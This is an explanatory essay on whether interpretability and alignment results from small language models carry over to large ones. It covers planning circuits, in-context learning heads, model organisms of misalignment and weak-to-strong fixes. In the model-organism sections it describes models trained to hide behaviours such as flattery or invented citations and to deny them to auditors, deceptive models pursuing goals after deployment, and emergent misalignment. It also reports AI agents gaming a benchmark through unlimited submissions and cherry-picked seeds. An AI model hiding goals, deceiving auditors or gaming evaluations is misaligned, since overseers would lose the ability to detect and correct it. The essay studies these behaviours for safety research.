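Some tasks have no small-model circuit to compare because the small models can't do them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with one and seven billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller versions also failed a test that required only matching an answer to its letter, with no other knowledge. The team suspects they failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard, so a small model trained on different data might succeed.

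The methods developed on small models still worked on Chinchilla. It has 5,120 attention heads, but the team found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When they replaced the outputs of these 45 components with those from another question, the model mostly gave the other question's answer. The most interesting of these components were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name.

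Knowledge of induction heads was less helpful for predicting the circuit. In the circuit Lieberum and colleagues found, a head in layer 24 first brings information about the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads use this information there to choose a letter, and they attend to the letters themselves. By analogy with induction heads, the researchers might have expected the model to carry each letter forward to the text of its answer, then attend to the correct text and pick up the letter there.

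The team then hypothesised that these heads recognise the right letter using a general feature for "the Nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between the answers made no real difference, which fits the hypothesis. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So although the team knew which heads to examine in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, they could not confidently predict what those heads would do with answers labelled 1, 2, C and D.

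## What do larger models do that smaller ones do not?

Most changes with size are less clear-cut than Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit, because a small model may do part of a task, or do all of it in a different way. The most detailed recent evidence concerns planning, in which a model chooses a word before writing the words that lead up to it. Planning matters for safety because a model that planned a lot internally could pursue a goal without revealing it in the text that people monitor.

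### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to output that word later than the next token (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit that word (backward planning). For example, when a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the later "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because a model can write "is" without knowing the capital.

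Their main test asked models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless it already represents the noun. "A" was correct for 353 of the 458 prompts, so always writing "a" would have been right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall for each article separately, meaning the share of prompts needing that article on which the model wrote it.

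In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all five had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model had a recall above 0.8 for "an".

The small models could work out the answer but failed to use it when choosing the word before it. In a second task, the prompt described five dogs, four of which leave, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The small models gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied, but when they chose the verb themselves, they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

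Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see what the successful models did. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they activated other features that promote "an".

The researchers then intervened on these planning features. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts it had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not. Neither intervention had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the plan matters mainly for overcoming the model's tendency to write "a". The effects also shrank when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to work largely through the features that promote the article.

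Multiplying the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests these models have a weak version of the same mechanism. When they failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active whether it succeeded or failed, and the two smallest models seldom had any.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold much lower. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one-noun answers, such as "an eye" or "a heart". They computed the average difference in activations between questions with one answer and questions with the other, then added it to the activations at the question mark. This changed both the noun and the article in every model.

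The experiment shows that even small models can use such information once someone supplies it. But the added vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions, which may include a direct signal for "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen give better evidence that the planned noun itself drives the choice between "a" and "an", and their two smallest models did not make that choice unaided.

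### Where a rhyme comes from

Lindsey and colleagues found planning over a longer distance in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". The team also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

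Haiku can evidently plan both forward and backward, but it may not always do so. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku had written the others without planning or their tools had missed the features.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets, even though the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features marking that the line was about to end caused the model to retrieve the sound it needed from the first line. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models use the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

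The test for backward planning was mostly negative. The researchers took second lines that a model had written with and without the replacement, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line, so the lines written with the replacement did not lead up to it any better.

Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from a different test. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and larger models generally did so more often. A model that prepares only the last few words of a line could pass this test, since "bathed in a golden" already suggests "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found features in the larger Qwen-3 models that set up short phrases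 such as "in the night".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which token carries the rhyme. They ran a model on a first line ending in a word such as "fright", but replaced the activations at one token with those from a version ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for some of their 14 models when they replaced the activations in every layer.

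| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The middle column is weak evidence of planning. The last word sets the sound of the rhyme, so changing that word would also affect a model that improvised. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence because the line break has no sound of its own. Only Gemma-3 27B showed one. In that model, the last word determined the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break did after that. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of the effect.

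These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts. But Maar and colleagues used steering vectors on 20 pairs of rhyme sounds and also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3 27B. They found one in only one other model, Gemma-2 9B. Size alone can't explain which models plan at the line break, since a model with 9 billion parameters does and one with 70 billion does not.

The Haiku result also failed to carry over to much smaller models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any replacement. When a feature for a rhyme word was injected at the line break, the injected word became the first word of the new line and the rhyme at the end stayed the same in 703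 of 720 lines.

Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Haiku result rather than a refutation, partly because the method finds features that make the model output a word and could miss features that it uses only to plan the word. If researchers had studied rhyme in these small models first, they might well have concluded that language models choose a rhyming word only when they are about to write it.

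### From copying a word to carrying a task

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, exist in both small and large models. They may not remain important in large ones, because another kind of head also helps models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by giving models examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They averaged each head's output over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer became more likely, that head was carrying information about the task. Adding up the average outputs of the m most effective heads gives the function vector for the task:

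v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā_m

The team built each vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from the outputs of ten attention heads. Adding the vector for opposites to a prompt with no examples makes the model produce opposites. Across six tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given examples.

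Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with the strongest of one kind, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads tend to behave somewhat like induction heads, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. To avoid this, they repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of the other kind.

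In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads had a similar effect to removing function-vector heads, but the gap widened as models grew. Above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm. The larger models still had induction heads, but these were no longer a main cause of this ability.

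Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from their measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for that difference in models above 345 million parameters. An engineer who assumed both measures captured the same ability would remove the wrong heads.

The trend with size is less certain for the smallest models. The 70-million-parameter model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and its function-vector heads were weak even before any were removed. Across the 12 models, the effect of removing these heads showed a clear trend with size, but their strength did not.

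The two kinds of head are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000 steps (roughly 32 billion tokens). Many heads that became function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then gradually stopped. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that learning to copy helps the model learn the more abstract mechanism. A function-vector head might instead combine copying with something else, but heads that do no copying matter more than we would expect if that were true.

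*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model lost their role or seemed to be replaced by other heads, unlike those in a 14-million-parameter model. The paper does not establish the cause.

However, size does not change every part of in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same parts of its proposed circuit in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models used more attention heads to read from the examples, much as larger Pythia models tended to use larger circuits.

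### Attention design

Frontier models also differ from the usual small ones in how they compute attention. In the multi-head attention of GPT-2 and Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each has its own queries. This saves memory, and Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar.

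Venkatesh argues that this choice affects a circuit's layout more than size does. One test used simple facts, such as the capital of France. For facts that all the models in a family knew, doing 80% of the possible damage took 135 removals in Pythia-160M, 50 in Pythia-1.4B and 93 in Pythia-6.9B, but only one in each of three Qwen2.5 models.

Factual recall also changed abruptly with size within the Qwen2.5 family. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion model, but by 97% in the 1.5-billion model and 93% in the 7-billion one. If this is right, someone who studied only the smallest model would have looked for the larger models' bottleneck in the wrong layer.

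The evidence for both claims is thin. Venkatesh had no two models that differed only in attention, so other differences between the families could explain the contrast. The paper covers three sizes, only one of them below the supposed threshold, so it is hard to say how abrupt the change is. For the smallest model, the paper also gives eight removals in the text but one in a table.

Counting removals is an unfair comparison too, because removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it, six or seven at once in these Qwen2.5 models. The first layer was also the bottleneck for choosing the right name in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, so it may do general processing that most tasks need. If so, removing it would reveal little about how the models recall facts.

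### A small network that took the more abstract route

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found a case in which small networks learned abstract rules while large ones relied on crude statistics. They trained networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. After "7 3 7 5 2" the answer is 5, because the first three tokens follow the pattern ABA and the next two begin another example of it. After "7 3 3 5 2" the pattern is ABB, so the answer is 2.

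A network could solve this by representing the pattern itself, whatever the tokens, which Li and Webb call a symbolic mechanism. To detect one, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, giving e_ABA and e_ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activations z at that token in every layer:

z ← z − e_ABA + e_ABB

If the network uses an abstract representation of the pattern, it should now answer as if the prompt followed ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens.

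When trained on data with only 50 different tokens, a network of 0.53 million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while one of 85.9 million parameters had a flip rate of 0%. The larger network reached high accuracy much sooner, apparently by using simple statistics about the tokens, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical solution and so had to learn the rule.

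The difference matters when the inputs change. In another experiment, with 100 tokens, the researchers trained the larger kind of network on data in which each token always played the same role, A or B. It did almost perfectly on similar prompts but failed when the roles were swapped. A safety test with only familiar prompts would not have shown which solution the network had learned.

More varied data removed the delay. With 500 or more different tokens, the larger network became symbolic as it learned the task. Networks without attention also became symbolic when their data were varied enough. Language models train on far more varied text, so the delay may be rare in them, or occur only on topics where they have little data. Both networks are also far smaller than language models, and they developed only one of the three kinds of attention head that earlier research had linked to abstract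 patterns in large models.

### Which differences a small model could have revealed

A researcher who studies only small models would have had a warning of some of these differences but not of others.

| Difference | Example | Warning from smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the small model | Planning for "an", for which Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B seldom have features | Very little, since there is almost nothing to examine |
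| Present but weak in the small model | Planning for "an" in Qwen-3 4B and 8B | Good, since boosting the features produced "an" |
| Present in the large model but no longer the main cause | Induction heads in learning from examples | Good from a range of sizes, none from the 70-million model alone |
| Same result by another route | Gemma-3 27B's use of the line break, and the larger network's early use of statistics | Poor, since the small models succeeded by other means |

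The last row is the most troublesome for safety, because when a small model does the task well, researchers have no obvious reason to doubt that a larger one does it the same way. Indirect signs can help, but they also produce false alarms. Ma and Rui trained probes to read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In Gemma-3, the probes did better at the line break than at the next token even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which might have hinted at what the 27-billion-parameter model would do. But the probes also did better at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which do not use the rhyme information there.

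Some of the work of finding circuits carries over between model sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict which components matter in a larger model from the importance of components in a smaller one. The method beat simple baselines for every pair of models tested. It worked best between Llama-3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and less well across larger gaps in size. Like the linear maps between models, it requires access to the larger model.

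Even a good warning sign may not show how large a model must be before a weak mechanism becomes reliable. Qwen-3 8B always chose "is" correctly in the task about the dogs, but it often wrote "a" where it needed "an". Someone who had tested only the first task would have expected the second kind of planning to appear in smaller models than it did.

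## Do models trained to show a flaw resemble models that develop it on their own?

AI model organisms are models that researchers train to show a trait. They raise the same questions about model size as any other source of evidence, but also raise the question of whether an implanted flaw works like one that develops on its own.

### Why researchers build flawed models

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) made the original case for training models to show a flaw. They argued that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal after release. Looking for natural examples would not help much, because a model good at deception would escape notice. If researchers train the deception in, they know it is there and can check whether a method finds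 or removes it.

Hubinger and colleagues ranked such demonstrations by realism. At the bottom, a model misbehaves because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to. Higher up, the behaviour appears in a training set-up that makes it likely, and above that, in ordinary training. At the top, it appears even though the developers train against it. Demonstrations at the bottom show only that the behaviour is possible, while those at the top would indicate how likely developers are to face it.

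They also suggested that if standard safety training removed the deception from every such organism, which they did not expect, that would be evidence that the danger is unlikely to arise in practice. But this inference depends on implanted traits being about as hard to remove as natural ones. If they are easier to remove, the result would be falsely reassuring.

### Making an organism and keeping score

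Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning an existing chatbot in one of three ways. The examples below use a preference for Italian food, one of the traits that *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained into small models.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations in which the assistant favours Italian dishes |
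| Synthetic documents | Invented articles, advertisements and CVs that reflect the preference |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to the same question, with the Italian one marked as better |

The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, training increases the margin

margin = log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. Anything the two answers share, such as their format, affects both terms and largely cancels out. With transcripts and documents, the model learns to imitate everything in the text, including its style.

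*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers score methods on such models. The team trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used either 6,000 transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by a stricter method that also penalised admissions. With two ways to implant each behaviour and two ways to hide it, the team made 56 models.

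An AI agent then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many opening passages for the tested model to continue. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall, though on one set of models they raised the success rate for a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

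The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts and given the stricter kind. The best tool's advantage came mostly from the document-trained models, which is unsurprising because the tool works by having a model continue a text. Testing it only on those models would have made it seem far more powerful than it is.

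### Emergent misalignment across sizes

Some model organisms develop a flaw that goes well beyond their training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes talked about harming people when the conversation had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It ranks above the lowest level of Hubinger and colleagues' scale, because nobody trained the model to be hostile in general.

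Turner and colleagues (2025) made stronger versions by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models, one of each kind, on 168 questions outside their training topics. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

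*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how the effect depends on model size in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12, and the effect was stronger in larger models (the correlation with size was 0.90). Part of this may be direct learning, since many test prompts also concerned people's safety. Only seven of the 12 got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

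Insecure code had a much less consistent effect. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, then repeated the comparison with a second random seed. Only two of the 12 open models were more misaligned than their secure-code copies both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. A researcher with only small models could have concluded that emergent misalignment is general or that it hardly exists, depending on whether they used the medical or the code data.

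The timing of the misalignment also depended on how researchers had produced it. The code-trained models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of the skill at writing insecure code. In the models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and stopping early never avoided it without losing more than a tenth of the skill.

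### The same flaw with different internals

Model organisms that misbehave in similar ways can have different mechanisms. Earlier research found a direction in the activations that could increase or reduce misalignment, and this direction was very similar in organisms trained on different bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this held for a wider range of training data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

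In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from it, it became more misaligned. Both models were trained from the same original model, so differences in size or architecture can't explain why the insecure-code direction didn't work. If a method for controlling misalignment can fail between two models trained to show it, there is little reason to assume that the method will work on a model that develops it on its own.

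Li and colleagues rewrote advice in the training data as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This change in format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Superficial features of the data can also make a flaw look easy to remove. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. This turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones.

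### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In the terms used for animal models, these organisms have some face validity, and the main doubt is about their construct validity. In *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) explain why training on a single narrow topic may produce an unrealistic trait. Such training leaves most of the model's behaviour unconstrained, so odd side effects can appear. It may also make the topic unusually prominent in the model's activations, and they suspect that what the model learns is more fragile. When Slocum trained models to believe false facts, colleagues who decoded the activations found signs of those facts even before anyone asked a relevant question.

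Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned that observation into a test. They ran an organism and the original model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computed the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_organism − h_original)

δ was often easy to interpret, even though the text had nothing to do with the trait and a realistic organism should reveal little on such text. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the tokens δ pointed to included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding δ to the activations of a model trained to love cats made it include cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

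The team studied 33 organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that scores well by reading such traces might therefore find nothing in a model whose flaw came from broad training.

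Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same topic, so the model can do better on those examples by always representing that topic. To test this, the team removed the difference from false-fact organisms built on three models. For each model, the organisms became worse on average at predicting their own training data. Those built on Qwen and Llama became better at predicting ordinary text, while those built on Gemma became slightly worse at it.

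If overfitting causes the traces, mixing ordinary text into the training data should weaken them. The team added web text in amounts ranging from a tenth of the training data about the false facts to twice as much. A tenth was enough to weaken the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. But the organisms also believed the false facts less firmly, especially the one based on Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have faded partly because the trait itself was weaker.

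### One trait, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues separated the effect of the training method from the strength of the trait. They built 61 model organisms from two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each had one of three harmless traits: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

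Six of the seven training methods added the trait to a finished chatbot using transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeated the original DPO stage of OLMo's training with the trait worked into some of the examples, which was possible because OLMo's developers have published its training data. This method was more realistic, since a trait that got into a developer's data by accident might enter a model in much the same way.

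The team adjusted the amount of training so that organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often when the relevant subject came up. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the realistic version's. The organisms rarely showed the trait on other subjects. One group's trait was too easy to spot from ordinary answers, so the team left that group out of the main results.

They then tried four methods for reading the trait from the activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would make more likely at the output, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers. The fourth method was steering with activation differences, much as Minder and colleagues had done.

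Results for the same trait often differed widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from trait to trait. For every trait, the realistic version was the hardest or second hardest to read with the oracle and with steering. This pattern did not hold for the logit lens on the Italian-food preference.

Distillation had a larger effect. The team trained 96 student models on answers from teacher models that already had a trait. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The table shows how often the oracle method identified the trait.

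| Organisms | Trait identified |
|---|---|
| All those trained directly | 41.1% |
| Realistic DPO versions alone | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The gap may exist because the students learned from ordinary answers and never saw the unnatural text used to train their teachers. Differences in the strength of the trait can't explain much of the gap, because the team tried to match each student's strength to its teacher's.

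The organisms are small, their traits are harmless, and the realistic version changed only one stage of training. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the team checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to read anyway. The results still undermine any benchmark built with a single training method. They also suggest current tools would do worse on a frontier model. The tools generally worked better when they could compare an organism with its unaltered original, and a model that developed a flaw during its main training may have no such original.

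### What counts as a realistic organism

It is tempting to conclude that the organisms that are hardest to read are the most realistic, but some may be hard to read because training damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that an organism should meet three objectives:

- It shows the trait when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the original model's general knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
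- Its written reasoning and activations look natural, with no obvious sign of the special training.

They found that many published organisms meet only the first. One suite consisted of two-billion-parameter models trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Across 80 of these models, the naturalness score for written reasoning was 46.7% of the original model's. One model gave no explanation when asked, so an auditor who failed to learn its rule that way would have learned little about how well asking works as an auditing method.

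Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms. Those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76), which complicates the idea that realism makes a trait harder to find. The relationship varied in a new set of organisms with biases in medical reasoning, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Among those biased by patients' race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy. Among those biased by gender, it revealed less in organisms that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities changes how readable its trait is.

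The medical organisms trained with DPO kept more of the original model's accuracy than those that imitated the biased answers directly. Wang and colleagues then improved them further by averaging their weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

At q = 1 this is the organism, and at q = 0 it is the original model. One organism recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients. Reducing q to 0.8 left this bias about as frequent as before, but at 0.6 and below it fell under the team's threshold. The organism's other scores moved closer to the original model's as q fell.

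Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which seems to contradict Minder and colleagues. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, mixing made the organism's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the organism picked up the style of the added chats. For example, 11.1% of the organism's answers used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% of the original's. But these organisms had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little for mixing to remove. Szablewski and colleagues, who kept the strength of the trait constant, found that mixing made the trait harder for the oracle to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The three teams mixed in different data and measured different things, but together their results show that mixing is an unreliable remedy.

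Every objective except the trait itself uses the original model as the standard of realism. That makes sense for a small accidental bias in an otherwise normal model, but less sense for a flaw that changes much of what a model does, because a model with such a flaw might look quite unlike a healthy one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies, and that researchers could optimise for them without making organisms more realistic. A direct test would compare an organism with a model that had developed the same trait unprompted, but none of these studies did this.

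### What an artificial flaw can show

The best defence of model organisms is that some conclusions don't require them to resemble natural cases closely.

| Conclusion | Does it survive the doubts about realism? |
|---|---|
| A model can have this trait. | Yes, since one organism is enough. |
| This method can miss the trait. | Yes, if the organism otherwise works normally. |
| This kind of training can cause the trait. | Yes, for similar models and data. |
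| This method is better than that one. | Only if it wins across several training methods. |
| This method would find the trait in a frontier model. | Not on this evidence alone. |
| This internal direction controls the trait in other models. | No, since it can fail even between two organisms. |

A tool's failure to find a planted trait is usually more informative than a success, because a success could be due to traces of narrow training. If a tool cannot find a trait that researchers put in an otherwise working model, nobody should treat a negative result on a frontier model as proof of safety. Still, a failure on a distilled organism shows only that the tool can miss a trait, because a natural flaw might be easier to find than one learned from a teacher's ordinary answers.

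Cloud and Slocum point out that some of the artificial features may be realistic. A model secretly planning against its developers might represent those plans in its activations even during unrelated tasks, much as the cat-loving model represents cats. If so, tools that read such traces would be more useful than the criticism suggests, but nobody can confirm this without a model that developed such plans on its own.

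Some real-world risks come from narrow fine-tuning itself. Companies let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own data, so a customer could cause emergent misalignment in the same way as a researcher. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and their result applies to such customers regardless of how flaws arise naturally.

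## Do fixes developed on small models work at full scale?

Researchers often develop fixes on small models, where each attempt takes minutes or hours, and hope the fixes will also work on frontier models. Drug developers similarly test treatments in mice before testing them in patients, and their record shows that few treatments are approved. Alignment research has no comparable record, but two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested fixes on larger models than the ones used to develop them, and their results differed.

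### From 0.97 to half a point

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

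W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a Qwen model with 4 billion, had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

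The team next tried two of the agents' methods on judging solutions to maths and coding problems. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, and these were much poorer for code.

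Finally, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full post gives its PGR on the Qwen models as 0.78, so the result doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 fails on a large model.

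The method tried on Sonnet 4 measures how strongly the untrained student prefers one reply to the other, and uses these preferences to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It then corrects the teacher's labels and trains the student on the corrected ones. On the production data, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. The company adds that it tried only one idea, and that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The coding result was an early sign of this, since the method that failed there also depended on the student's untrained judgement.

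As with NXY-059, the stroke drug that failed in patients, we can't tell the cause from the failure alone. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The gains on Qwen may also have been partly illusory. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so the test data were no longer truly unseen, and some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best result. The team disqualified the cheating it detected.

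Tests on small models can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models.

### Ten fixes on somewhat larger models

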